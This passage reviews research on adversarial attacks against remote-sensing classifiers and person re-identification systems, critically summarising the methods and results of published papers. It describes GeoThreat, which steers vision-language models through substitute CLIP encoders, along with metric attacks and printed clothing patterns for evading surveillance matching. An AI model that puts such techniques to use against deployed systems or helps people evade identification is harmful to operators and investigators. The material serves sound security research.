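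Chen and colleagues concluded that the network's architecture matters a great deal, but the results in the table give reason to doubt the attack. On NWPU-RESISC45, the one-step and iterated attacks fooled ResNet50 on the same number of images, 3,608, whereas iteration made a large difference in the attacks on pose estimators. An attacker with full access to the weights should also have succeeded at least once in 1,680 attempts. The paper doesn't state the perturbation budget or the number of steps, so readers can't tell whether InceptionV1 resisted the attack or the attack was badly tuned.

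### Which wrong class?

The more lasting contribution of Chen and colleagues is the finding that attacked images of one class are mostly misclassified into a few particular classes, which they called attack selectivity. To explain it, they took each image's feature vector from the last layer of the network, projected the vectors into a low-dimensional map with t-SNE, a visualisation method, and measured how far apart the classes lie. In the examples they show for ResNet50 on UC Merced, the wrong classes were among the five nearest neighbours of the true class.

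Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the perturbation budget lets an image move only a short way in feature space, so it crosses into a neighbouring class. This is plausible, but t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than distances between clusters, and they did not check whether the network makes the same mistakes on unaltered images. The explanation also fits poorly with their finding that most of the wrong answers were "beach". Their opening example is an aeroplane that the network classifies as a beach with 99.87% confidence, and although the two classes may be neighbours inside the network, they hardly look alike to a person.

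Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) wrote a second paper on the effect, *Attack Selectivity of Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification*, and others found it with different attacks. *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images* (2022) reports that one fixed pattern made a VGG19 network assign over 88% of a 38-class validation set to just three classes. The 38 classes can't all be similar to the same three, so here the pattern itself probably supplies the features of the wrong class, as the universal patterns for pose models supplied false limbs. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) reports that in radar images of vehicles, each class was mainly mistaken for two to five others, and that these confusions were similar across attacks and networks.

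Attack selectivity affects how much harm an untargeted attack does. A map that confuses dense with medium housing is still somewhat useful, but a classifier that labels an aeroplane as a beach misses the aeroplane. Both errors count equally in the usual success rate.

### Twenty-three classifiers under one set of attacks

In a broader comparison, Mei and colleagues trained 23 classifiers on half of AID, a set of 10,000 aerial images in 30 classes. They tested the classifiers with seven kinds of natural noise, each at five strengths, and with five digital attacks. Most of the classifiers are convolutional networks, and four are transformers (two versions each of Swin and ViT).

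AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no hand-tuning, reduced every classifier's accuracy to below 0.05% when given full access to the weights. FGSM was much weaker. Most classifiers kept more than half their accuracy at its smallest perturbation budget, and most fell below 30% at larger budgets. Mei and colleagues rate the momentum version of FGSM as the strongest attack overall. Its advantage must come from attacks on models other than the one used to compute the noise, because AutoAttack leaves almost no room for improvement in the white-box case.

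They also conclude that transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks, especially in the black-box case. Their white-box rankings support this only in part.

| Test | Most robust model | Second | Transformers in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-169 | 2 |
| Gaussian noise | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-152 | 2 |
| Rain | Swin-T | Swin-S | 2 |
| Fog | Swin-T | ResNet-101 | 1 |
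| FGSM, small budget | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | 4 |
| FGSM, medium budget | ResNeXt-50 | ResNeXt-101 | 0 |
| PGD, ten steps | ResNeXt-50 | ShuffleNetV2-x2.0 | 0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | 2 |

Transformers did best against a weak attack but dropped out of the top five when the attacker took ten steps or used a larger perturbation budget. Swin-T led in rain, snow and fog but was not in the top five under PGD, so a good result in bad weather does not predict resistance to an attacker. Larger models were generally more robust to natural noise, but size made no difference under white-box attacks.

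Mei and colleagues ran a similar test on 20 object detectors trained on DOTA aerial images. Random and salt-and-pepper noise lowered the detectors' mean average precision most, while rain, snow and fog lowered it less. YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 were the most robust, followed by a Swin transformer.

The attacks on detectors used printed patches in a scene filmed or photographed at a scale of 1:400, and the results are average confidences for 18 aircraft. A patch computed on the detector SSD and placed on the aircraft reduced SSD's confidence from 0.996 to 0.179 and YOLOv2's from 0.862 to zero. Confidence fell less for the Swin transformer, from 0.998 to 0.931, and for the largest YOLOv5, from 0.909 to 0.838. Patterns in the background around the aircraft worked better, and in the white-box test ten of the 20 detectors no longer found any of the aircraft. Because these figures are confidences rather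 than average precision, they can't be compared with the results for natural noise to determine whether the attacks or the noise do more harm.

### Models pretrained on Earth observation

The classifiers in these studies learned one task from labelled images. Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a broad collection of data and then adapted to several tasks. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested such models for Earth observation on six tasks, using twelve corruptions, from haze and missing sensor lines to rotation, each at five strengths. The test shows how much the type of pretraining affects a model's stability, although none of the corruptions is an adversarial attack.

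Some of the models had learned to fill in hidden parts of an image, others to match images with captions. A third group joins an image encoder to a language model and answers questions in text. On AID, the accuracies in per cent included:

| Model | Pretraining | Clean | Mean under corruption | Motion blur | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVSA | Filling in images | 84.6 | 55.3 | 23.5 | 76.9 |
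| SATLAS | Grouped with the above by Li and colleagues | 90.9 | 74.1 | 32.4 | 72.5 |
| GeoRSCLIP, large | Matching captions | 97.4 | 91.8 | 71.0 | 97.2 |
| GeoChat | With a language model | 65.9 | 61.7 | 48.7 | 65.1 |
| VHM | With a language model | 80.6 | 76.7 | 59.7 | 80.5 |

The models in the first group lost 12 to 29 percentage points on average, those trained on captions lost 5 to 8, and those with a language model lost 4 to 5. Li and colleagues suggest that matching images with text teaches a network general concepts, which are less disturbed by blur and noise than fine detail is.

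That shared training may be a weakness against a deliberate attack. Vision-language models often use an image encoder from the CLIP family, which anyone can download and use as a substitute model. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) built such an attack for satellite images in *GeoThreat*. The victim model answers in free text, so the attacker has no fixed list of classes to aim at. Instead, the attacker picks a target image and tries to make the victim model describe the altered image as if it were the target.

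A CLIP encoder cuts an image into patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers, plus one token for the whole image. At every step, GeoThreat feeds the altered image and the target image to several encoders and selects the patches of the altered image that both influence the encoder's result and respond most to the target. It then changes the pixels as in iterated FGSM, using gradients averaged over all encoders, to bring the whole-image token closer to the target's and the selected patches' tokens closer to those of matching patches in the target image.

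Fu and colleagues report that this attack steered the answers of general-purpose models and of GeoChat without access to their weights, and that it outperformed earlier attacks. They argue that the patch-level part was needed because understanding a satellite image requires both its details and its overall layout, and models differ in how they combine the two. If so, attacks on satellite images should transfer less easily between models than attacks on everyday photographs.

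### Are overhead images easier to attack?

Classifiers for overhead images might be more fragile than classifiers for photographs, because overhead images have no fixed upright orientation, many of their objects cover only a few pixels, their land classes resemble one another, and labelled examples are scarce. Testing this would require training the same network on each kind of image, with equal numbers of images and classes, and attacking both trained classifiers with the same budget. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Mei and colleagues made that comparison.

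The closest evidence on orientation is the rotation test in *REOBench*, which did not involve an attacker. Rotating the images lowered SATLAS's score by 18 percentage points and GeoRSCLIP's by 0.2, so the choice of model matters more than satellite images' lack of a fixed upright orientation.

The small scale of satellite images hinders an attacker who has to work on the ground, but not one who can edit the image file. Czaja and colleagues found that their adversarial squares succeeded less often when they covered fewer pixels. Scenes of stadiums, shopping malls and amusement parks resisted the attack, probably because the software shrinks every scene to the same size, which leaves a 50-metre square with very few pixels in a large scene.

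Attack selectivity shows which classes the attacked images are mistaken for, but not that similar classes are easier to confuse. Chen and colleagues argue that images near a class boundary are the most vulnerable. They did not measure how much noise is needed to cause errors in each class. A simple test would be to merge UC Merced's separate classes for dense, medium and sparse housing and repeat the attack.

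The evidence that scarce labels make classifiers easier to fool is mixed. ResNet50 was fooled on 86% of images from UC Merced, which has 100 images per class, but on only 14 to 16% from the two larger sets. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to the richer features in the larger sets. However, InceptionV1 does not show this pattern, and its fooling rate under the one-step attack on UC Merced is the lowest in the table. The data sets also differ in many ways besides size.

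Scarce labels lead developers to fine-tune public pretrained networks, which helps attackers. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) describes an attack that uses the public network to compute noise that increases the activity of chosen neurons. The noise also fools satellite models fine-tuned from that network, even though the attacker knows nothing about the task they perform.

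## Attacking the ranking in person re-identification from 2019

Unlike a satellite classifier, a re-identification model is used without its class layer after training. An attacker who has the full model can put the layer back and run FGSM against it, but the attack may change the predicted class without changing the ranking.

### Crossing a boundary without changing a distance

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The class layer separates two people from the training set, A and B, by the sign of the first number, positive for A and negative for B. The system is searching for a woman who is not in the training set. Her probe lies at (0.2, 0), another photograph of her in the gallery at (0.6, 0), and a stranger's photograph at (0.2, 1). The perturbation budget lets an attacker move an embedding by a distance of 1 in any direction.

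| Attack | Probe | Her gallery image | Squared distance to her image | Squared distance to the stranger | First result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.2, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.16 | 1.00 | Her |
| On the class, both images | (−0.8, 0) | (−0.4, 0) | 0.16 | 2.00 | Her |
| On the class, gallery image only | (0.2, 0) | (−0.4, 0) | 0.36 | 1.00 | Her |
| On the distance, gallery image only | (0.2, 0) | (1.6, 0) | 1.96 | 1.00 | Stranger |

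Both attacks on the class fool the classifier, since every altered image crosses the line and the class layer switches from A to B. If the attacker alters both images, they move together and the distance between them stays exactly the same. If the attacker alters only the gallery image, it passes the probe on its way to the line and ends up hardly further from the probe than before. The attack on the distance moves the gallery image away from the line, so the class layer still assigns it to A, but the search now returns the stranger first.

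Bai and colleagues compared two attack losses on Market-1501, one targeting the class scores and the other the distance. Both attacks altered only gallery images and used the same iterated method and budget, ε = 5, against a ResNet-50 model. The attack on the class scores reduced mAP from 77.5 to 52.9, and the attack on the distance reduced it to 0.37.

*Open Set Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) explains why a classifier attack does some damage, and why that damage is limited. The class layer computes its scores from the embedding *f* as *Wf* + *b*, where *W* has one row of weights for each person in the training set. Lowering the score of the most likely person therefore moves the embedding in the direction opposite to that person's row. If the probe shows someone who was not in the training set, that row describes a different person, and moving away from it may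 not move the embedding away from the probe's true matches.

Their alternative ignores the class layer and turns the embedding round. The attack minimises

$$J(x^{*})=\left\lVert \frac{F(x^{*})}{\lVert F(x^{*})\rVert}+\frac{F(x)}{\lVert F(x)\rVert}\right\rVert^2$$

which is zero when the altered image's embedding points exactly opposite to the original one. A gallery image whose cosine similarity to the probe was 0.8 would then have a similarity of −0.8. Zheng and colleagues altered the probes of Market-1501 and left the gallery alone, with these rank-1 accuracies for a ResNet-50 that reaches 88.6% on clean images:

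| Attack on the probe | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class score, one step | 67.0% | 38.8% | 8.5% |
| Class score, iterated | 61.2% | 28.1% | 10.9% |
| Towards the least likely class, iterated | 69.6% | 29.9% | 4.9% |
| Opposite direction, iterated | 53.6% | 11.0% | 0.7% |

If the perturbation is large enough, even an attack that doesn't target the embedding ruins the search. Attacking the embedding had the clearest advantage at ε = 8 and none at ε = 2. The advantage also depends on the model. Against a stronger system from 2018, the opposite-direction attack left a rank-1 accuracy of 34.0% at ε = 16, compared with 37.1% for plain one-step FGSM on the class score.

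### The distance as the loss

The metric attack of Bai and colleagues is the ordinary gradient-sign attack with one part replaced. The attacker takes the trained network, discards its training loss and uses the distance *d*(*p*, *x*) between a probe *p* and a gallery image *x* instead:

$$x^{*}_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{*}_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\,d(p,x^{*}_t)\big)\Big),\qquad x^{*}_0=x$$

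With the squared Euclidean distance, the gradient with respect to the gallery embedding is 2(*F*(*x*) − *F*(*p*)), which points directly away from the probe. With α = 1 and ε = 5, the attack takes about six steps. It can use any differentiable distance, including learned ones that weight the dimensions of the embedding differently.

The formula as written is the untargeted form, which an attacker would apply to gallery images of the person in the probe. This pushes those images down the ranking, but the attacker can't predict whose images will replace them. In the targeted form, the attacker picks gallery images of somebody else and subtracts the step, which moves them towards the probe and up the ranking. Bai and colleagues were surprised that a search for a woman then returned pictures of men.

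One of their examples combines the two forms. A probe had a similarity of 0.829 to a gallery image of the same person and 0.120 to an image of a different person. After the attack on the two gallery images, the similarities nearly swapped, to 0.105 and 0.803. The probe was unchanged, and neither gallery image looked different to a human viewer.

In the main tests, Bai and colleagues computed noise on one model and measured mAP on six. Four of the six were their own. Three of these were trained on class labels, and the fourth used the same ResNet-50 network as one of them but was trained with the triplet loss. The other two, HACNN and Mancs, were leading 2018 systems that use attention to handle misaligned images. The table shows results for noise computed on the class-trained ResNet-50 at ε = 5, so the first row is white-box and the rest are black-box.

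| Model searched with | Market-1501, clean | Iterated | With momentum | DukeMTMC, clean | Iterated | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, classes | 77.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 67.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| ResNeXt-50, classes | 78.2 | 25.1 | 22.2 | 67.9 | 22.7 | 17.2 |
| DenseNet-121, classes | 79.1 | 29.4 | 25.5 | 68.3 | 28.4 | 22.0 |
| ResNet-50, triplet loss | 67.9 | 24.1 | 21.4 | 57.3 | 18.0 | 14.1 |
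| HACNN | 75.3 | 43.5 | 38.0 | 64.4 | 41.7 | 34.0 |
| Mancs | 82.5 | 34.7 | 30.9 | 72.9 | 32.1 | 24.7 |

In the white-box case, the attack destroys the ranking almost completely. In the black-box case, the momentum version works best and leaves the models with between a quarter and a half of their clean mAP. The triplet-trained ResNet-50 and the DenseNet both keep 32% of their score on Market-1501, so sharing a network design with the source model gave the attack no visible advantage once the training loss differed. Among the pose estimators, by contrast, noise transferred best between related designs.

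An attacker can improve transfer by averaging the distances from several models. This is simpler than combining classifiers, because the models don't need to share a list of classes. Noise from the best single source model reduced the class-trained ResNet-50 to an mAP of 22.3 on Market-1501, and noise made on the three other base models together reduced it to 14.6. The search keeps slightly more of its accuracy if the attacker computes noise for the Euclidean distance and the system ranks by a learned one, or the reverse.

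### What the attacker has to hold

The metric attack needs the probe images as well as the model's weights, since Bai and colleagues used the probes as the reference when they altered the gallery. But someone who wants to disappear from a database rarely knows which photograph an investigator will search with.

Another photograph of the same person will usually do instead. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2020), in *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks*, call such a reference image a guide. A pushing guide shows the same person as the attacked image, and the attack increases the distance to it. A pulling guide shows someone else, and the attack decreases the distance to it. Pushing away from one image also pushes away from similar images, because of the triangle inequality (which holds for ordinary, unsquared distances):

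$$D(x^{*},b)\;\ge\;D(x^{*},g)-D(g,b)$$

If the guide *g* and an unseen photograph *b* of the same person are 0.3 apart, and the attack moves the altered image *x*\* to a distance of 1.2 from *g*, then *x*\* is at least 0.9 from *b*. There is no such guarantee with a pulling guide, because an image can move towards a different person and still lie close to other photographs of its own person.

The self-metric attack needs no second photograph because it uses the original image as the reference to push away from. The squared distance from an image to itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero and a gradient attack can't start. The attacker therefore first adds random noise within the perturbation budget, then increases the noisy copy's distance from the original step by step.

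The furthest-negative attack assumes an attacker with a whole collection of images. It averages the embeddings of each person in the collection and picks the person whose average lies furthest from the attacked image. Each step then adds the gradients for all pushing guides and subtracts those for all pictures of the chosen person:

$$\Delta=\sum_{g\,\in\,\text{same person}}\nabla_{x^{*}}D(x^{*},g)\;-\sum_{g\,\in\,\text{furthest person}}\nabla_{x^{*}}D(x^{*},g)$$

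The second sum pulls the image's embedding towards those of other people. With pushing alone, the embedding may drift into an empty region and have to move far before an image of someone else becomes its nearest neighbour.

Bouniot and colleagues altered the probes and took their guides from the other probes, so the attacker never used the gallery. These are the mAP values at ε = 5 when the system ranks by Euclidean distance:

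| Attack | Other images needed | Market-1501, class-trained | Market-1501, triplet | DukeMTMC, class-trained | DukeMTMC, triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.0 | 67.7 | 64.9 | 60.8 |
| Opposite direction | None | 43.7 | 25.7 | 39.4 | 23.5 |
| One pushing guide | One of the same person | 3.2 | 0.25 | 3.7 | 0.40 |
| Self-metric | None | 2.3 | 0.18 | 2.5 | 0.17 |
| Furthest-negative | Several of both people | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

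The furthest-negative attack is the strongest in every column, but the practical difference is small because a search with an mAP of 2.3 is already useless. An attacker who has the model's weights and wants to evade detection therefore gains little from collecting more photographs. Extra photographs matter more at smaller perturbation budgets, where several pushing guides beat both the single guide and the self-metric attack. Pulling became more effective than pushing only at ε = 5 and above.

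The opposite-direction attack did much worse in Bouniot and colleagues' tests than in the paper that introduced it. With ranking by cosine similarity, it lowered mAP on Market-1501 only from 77.5 to 75.7 at ε = 5. Zheng and colleagues had reported a drop from 70.3 to 38.2 at the smaller budget of 4, also with a ResNet-50 and cosine similarity. The implementations presumably differ, and until the difference is identified, this attack's low ranking is less certain than the rest of the table.

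Researchers still use the other attacks to test defences. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses the iterated metric attack, the self-metric attack and the furthest-negative attack. At ε = 8, these attacks reduced the rank-1 accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50 on Market-1501 from 92.0% to between 0.2% and 2.0%. Adversarially trained models kept more of their accuracy.

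### Reversing the order of results

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*, attack the order of the results as a whole. Their mis-ranking loss is the triplet loss with the roles exchanged. For an altered image *a*, with *n* running over the images of other people in a training batch and *b* over the other images of the same person, it is

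$$\Big[\max_{n}\,d(a,n)-\min_{b}\,d(a,b)+\Delta\Big]_+$$

In the paper's formula, the images *n* and *b* also contain noise. The maximum picks the furthest stranger and the minimum picks the closest true match, which are the two cases the model separates most easily. The loss reaches zero only when every stranger in the batch is closer than every true match by at least the margin Δ.

Suppose two true matches lie at squared distances of 0.2 and 0.4, two strangers lie at 1.0 and 1.6, and the margin is 0.3. The loss is 1.6 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.7. If the attack moves the matches to 1.5 and 1.9 and the strangers to 0.7 and 1.1, the bracket contains 1.1 − 1.5 + 0.3 = −0.1, so the loss is zero and both strangers rank ahead of both matches.

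The other attacks compute new gradients for every image. Wang and colleagues instead train a generator, a network that takes in an image and outputs noise to add to it. During training, the re-identification model stays fixed and supplies the gradients. Afterwards the generator needs only the image, so attackers can use it on a system whose weights they can't access.

The generator learns from four losses. The first is the mis-ranking loss. The second, a misclassification loss, favours the least likely training person and spreads some of the probability over the other wrong ones. The third comes from a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish altered images from real ones at three scales. The fourth penalises visible differences in brightness, contrast and structure. On AlignedReID, a system that matches body parts separately, the attack reduced rank-1 accuracy from 91.8%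 to 13.7% using the misclassification loss without mis-ranking, 4.5% using mis-ranking without misclassification, and 1.4% using both. Attacking the class layer evidently still helps, even though the layer is a poor target by itself.

That fall from 91.8% to 1.4%, at ε = 16, is the paper's main result. The attack left ten systems tested on Market-1501 with accuracies between 0.9% and 5.0%. The paper's text reports all of them as below 3.9%, but PCB, another part-based system, was still at 5.0%. Training on extra images made by generative networks raised some systems' clean accuracy but didn't protect them from the attack.

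The case for the generator rests on black-box attacks, because its white-box results are weaker than they look. It left a ResNet-50 with an mAP of 4.4 at ε = 16, while the metric attack of Bai and colleagues had left one with 0.37 at ε = 5. The models were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but the generator was less effective even with about three times the perturbation budget. At ε = 10, AlignedReID still ranked the right person first in 24.4% of searches. The generator also has little speed advantage, since Bouniot and colleagues needed only about five minutes on one graphics card to attack all 3,368 probes of Market-1501 with their slowest method.

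### Fewer pixels, stronger noise

Wang and colleagues also limit how many pixels the attack may change. The discriminator outputs a map that scores each pixel. The method adds random numbers to the scores, turns them into probabilities, and keeps the adversarial noise only at the *k* most probable pixels. Selecting the top *k* has no usable gradient, so backpropagation uses the probabilities instead.

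| Share of pixels changed | Rank-1, normal noise | Rank-1, stronger noise |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.4% | – |
| 1/2 | 39.3% | – |
| 1/4 | 72.7% | 0.3% |
| 1/8 | – | 0.6% |
| 1/16 | – | 8.2% |
| 1/32 | – | 59.4% |
| 1/64 | – | 75.5% |

With the normal perturbation budget, the attack loses much of its effect when it alters only half the pixels. The attacker can compensate by changing each of those pixels more, as long as the attack covers at least about a sixteenth of the image. Wang and colleagues put the limit at a thirty-second, but the re-identification search still succeeds in 59.4% of cases at that level.

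The selected pixels cluster on the upper body, which Wang and colleagues take to be the region that dominates recognition. Their control experiment only weakly supports this. With random Gaussian noise, rank-1 accuracy was 79.4% when the noise was at the selected positions and 81.9% when it was at random positions. With uniform noise, the figures were 50.7% and 51.1%. The learned pattern of the noise seems to matter far more than its location.

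### Unknown models and unknown data

For the black-box tests, Wang and colleagues trained the generator on AlignedReID and used it to attack systems with different training data, a different design or both. The table also lists the clean rank-1 accuracies that the paper reports for the attacked systems.

| Generator trained on | Attacked system | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignedReID, Market-1501 | AlignedReID, CUHK03 | 61.5% | 4.9% |
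| AlignedReID, CUHK03 | AlignedReID, Market-1501 | 91.8% | 34.3% |
| AlignedReID, Market-1501 | HACNN, Market-1501 | 90.6% | 14.8% |
| AlignedReID, Market-1501 | LSRO, Market-1501 | 89.9% | 17.0% |
| AlignedReID, Market-1501 | PCB, Market-1501 | 88.6% | 31.7% |
| AlignedReID, Market-1501 | HACNN, CUHK03 | 48.0% | 3.6% |
| AlignedReID, Market-1501 | LSRO, DukeMTMC | 72.0% | 19.4% |
| AlignedReID, Market-1501 | Mudeep, CUHK03 | 32.1% | 19.4% |

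(In the Mudeep test, the attack changed only 4,000 pixels per image.)

An attack that takes a system from about 90% to 15 or 30% without access to its weights is serious. Wang and colleagues describe the attack across data sets as almost as good as the white-box attack. That description fits the first row, but in the second row a third of the searches still succeed, compared with 1.4% in the white-box test. They also infer that data sets are not the cause of the weakness, although the result depends heavily on which of the two data sets the generator learned from.

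HACNN's results show that a robustness ranking under one attack may not hold under another. On Market-1501, it was the most robust of the systems against noise from the plain models of Bai and colleagues, but the weakest of the three against noise from the AlignedReID generator. Wang and colleagues suspected that its attention mechanism makes it easier to attack. The two groups used different sources, losses and perturbation budgets, so neither result settles whether attention improves robustness.

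Later work tested transferable attacks under harder conditions. *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds tests on systems trained on different data from the images they search.

### Access to the image file

All of these attacks are digital, so the attacker has to edit the images after capture. The benchmarks consist of images already cropped to one person, and the attacks add noise directly to the pixels of these crops. In a working system, the attacker would often have to alter the images after the person detector has cropped them.

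An attack's uses depend on which images the attacker can alter. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021), which covers image search in general, distinguishes attacks on the query from attacks on the candidates. To alter the query, or probe, an attacker must reach the one picture that an investigator is about to search with. Zheng and colleagues preferred to alter the probe because a gallery may hold millions of images, but a person who only wants to vanish from the gallery needs to alter just the pictures of himself, and keep doing so as cameras add new ones. Bai and colleagues mention criminals hiding in a database, and also a benign use, protecting people with sensitive identities from tracking. An attacker who can alter the gallery could also delete the pictures, but altered files stay in place and look normal.

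Wang and colleagues introduce their attack with the example of criminals who disguise themselves with bags, hats and glasses, but their experiments add noise to image files and test no physical disguises. To test the attack on what they call a real-world system, they uploaded a few altered pictures, with noise budgets of 20 to 40, to a Baidu service that lists people's attributes, and it no longer recognised the backpacks. The service does not match people across cameras. An attacker who controls only his own appearance needs a pattern that still works when a camera captures it, which advPattern, a clothing attack from 2019, aimed to provide.

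## Patterned clothing against surveillance cameras from 2019

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) describe in *advPattern* what they believe was the first physical attack on deep re-identification models. The attacker prints a pattern, attaches it to his clothes and walks past the cameras.

Unlike an attacker who edits image files, a person wearing an adversarial pattern can't alter only one of the images being compared, because the pattern appears in every picture of him, including the probe. A conspicuous print would normally make two photographs of the same person easier to match. An adversarial pattern has to make them harder to match, so it must affect the embedding differently in each camera's images.

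### Separating one person's images

The attacker in *advPattern* has the model's weights but can't edit any image. He doesn't know which picture an investigator will search with or which pictures the gallery will hold. But he needs photographs of himself from each camera's position. Wang and colleagues suggest he could get them by secretly placing his own cameras next to the surveillance cameras.

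Pictures from one camera share an angle, a background and a colour cast, and the attack exaggerates these differences between cameras. Each step of the optimisation draws three pictures of the wearer: *x*ᵒ and *x*⁺ from the same camera and *x*⁻ from another. It then adjusts the pattern δ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x^{o}_{\delta},x^{-}_{\delta})-\beta f(x^{o}_{\delta},x^{+}_{\delta})\big]$$

where *f* is the model's similarity score, the subscript δ means that the picture includes the pattern, and β sets the weight of the second term.

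If β = 1 and the wearer's pictures have a similarity of 0.9 within one camera and 0.8 across cameras, the value is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. A pattern that lowers both similarities to 0.4 gives a value of 0, which is worse than no pattern. A pattern that lowers the similarity across cameras to 0.4 but keeps it at 0.85 within a camera gives −0.45. The second term keeps each camera's pictures in a tight group, so moving the groups apart should also separate pictures the attacker never took. However, the wearer stays easy to match within a single camera's footage.

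For impersonation, the attack also draws a picture *t* of the target person and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x^{o}_{\delta},t)+\lambda_1 f(x^{o}_{\delta},x^{+}_{\delta})-\lambda_2 f(x^{o}_{\delta},x^{-}_{\delta})\big]$$

The new first term pulls the wearer's embedding towards the target's. The other two terms serve the same purposes as before and are weighted by λ₁ and λ₂.

Wang and colleagues used a form of expectation over transformation to make the pattern work at more than one spot on the pavement. They collected pictures from every camera at several distances and angles, added shifted and rescaled copies, and randomly varied the blur and brightness.

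### Five people at fourteen positions

For the tests, Wang and colleagues built a data set called PRCS, with 10,800 cropped images of 30 people recorded by three cameras on campus streets. They attacked two models. Model A is a siamese network, which learns from pairs of images, and model B learns embeddings through ordinary classification. Without an attack, the models' rank-1 accuracies on PRCS were 87.9% and 84.7%.

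In the digital tests, software pasted the pattern onto the images. On images not used to design the pattern, rank-1 accuracy was 4.2% for model A and 10.4% for model B. When the target was another person from PRCS, the impersonation attack put that person first in 74.4% of searches with model A and 78.4% with model B.

Five of the 30 people then wore printed patterns at 14 positions, between 4.4 and 9.7 metres from one of the cameras. Each search used a picture from one position as the probe, and the gallery included 12 pictures of the wearer from the other cameras. Evasion was tested on model A only and impersonation on model B only. Grouped by distance, the published results average as follows:

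| Distance | Positions | Wearer still ranked first (evasion) | Target ranked first (impersonation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 m | 5 | 16% | 40% |
| 7 to 8 m | 4 | 10% | 65% |
| Over 8 m | 5 | 48% | 40% |

Evasion worked much less well beyond 8 metres. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to distance and wide angles, both of which make the pattern harder for the camera to record. The evidence for angle is weaker, because the search found the wearer in only 20% of cases at the widest angle, 47 degrees, but in 80% at 38 degrees and 8.8 metres. Impersonation shows no clear trend with distance.

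Over all positions, the paper reports a rank-1 accuracy of 27.1% under evasion and a 47.1% success rate for impersonation. Its abstract presents the evasion result as a fall from 87.9% to 27.1%, and surveys such as *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) repeat this comparison. The two numbers come from different tests, as the 87.9% is model A's score on the PRCS test images of all 30 people. For the five wearers at the 14 positions, the published drops imply that the search always succeeded without the pattern. The 14 results under attack also average 25.7%, not 27.1%. A like-for-like comparison is therefore a fall from 100% to about 26%, steeper than the one in the abstract but based on only five people.

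The sample is even smaller than it looks. Wang and colleagues ran 100 searches per position, yet every rank-1 figure is a multiple of 20%. The most likely explanation is that the model either always or never found a given wearer at a given position. That would leave 70 separate outcomes, one for each wearer at each position. An average of 25.7% would be 18 of the 70 and 27.1% would be 19, so the two averages would differ by one wearer at one position.

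The printed pattern was also much weaker than the digital one. In the digital test, the average similarity between the wearer's pictures fell from 0.88 to 0.48 for model A. In the physical test, it fell only from about 0.84 to 0.69. The smaller drop was still often enough for the attack to succeed, because some stranger in the gallery scored higher than the wearer. The digital tests used a gallery with 29 other people from PRCS and 750 from Market-1501. The attack would probably succeed less often if an investigator searched only the people who passed within the same half hour, because fewer strangers could rank ahead of the wearer.

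All the tests used the three cameras the attacker had prepared for, so they can't show whether the pattern works on other cameras. The tests also compared the pattern only with no pattern. A comparison with an ordinary printed logo of the same size would have shown how much of the effect came from the optimisation.

### Being matched once in five searches

A surveillance network gives the search more than one chance. If the wearer escapes a match with a probability of 1 − 0.271 = 0.729, and five comparisons are independent, the probability of escaping all of them is

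$$0.729^5\approx 0.21$$

With ten comparisons it is about 4%. On this calculation, an attack that usually works on one search would usually fail against a network.

But the comparisons are probably not independent, because the wearer, the garment and the model are the same each time. The results by position show this dependence, since the search never ranked a wearer first at four of the 14 positions but did so 80% of the time at another. If all five comparisons involve the same position but are otherwise independent, the probability of escaping all five is the average of the fifth powers of the 14 escape rates, or 42%. If the comparisons always agree, it stays at about 73%.

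| Assumption about five comparisons | Never matched |
|---|---|
| Fully independent | 21% |
| Same position, otherwise independent | 42% |
| Always the same result | 73% |

Pictures from consecutive moments at one camera belong near the bottom of the table, and pictures from several cameras at different distances belong closer to the top. A camera the attacker had not prepared for could lower his chances further. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, add that a system may recognise people by face and gait together. A pattern designed to disturb a whole-body embedding has no obvious effect on face or gait recognition.

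### Later attacks on matching

Su, Li and Gong (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification*, tested clothing against models that do the harder task of matching daytime colour images with infrared images taken at night. Colour helps little in this task, so they guessed that the models rely on outlines and edges. They trained a generator to produce patterns that make the edges in a person's visible images differ from those in the same person's infrared images. They did not use the model under attack to train the generator, so an attacker needs no access to that model's weights.

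Three people wore the resulting camouflage-style clothes. The model ranked them first in 70 to 85% of searches before the attack and in none afterwards. The share of searches in which they appeared among the first five results fell from 100% to between 5 and 15%. The gallery held only 20 people, and Su and colleagues report 20 tests. The comparison was again with clothes that lacked the pattern, so it doesn't show whether a random camouflage print, which also adds edges, would work as well. Still, the attack doesn't require access to the model, which makes the threat more realistic than in *advPattern*.

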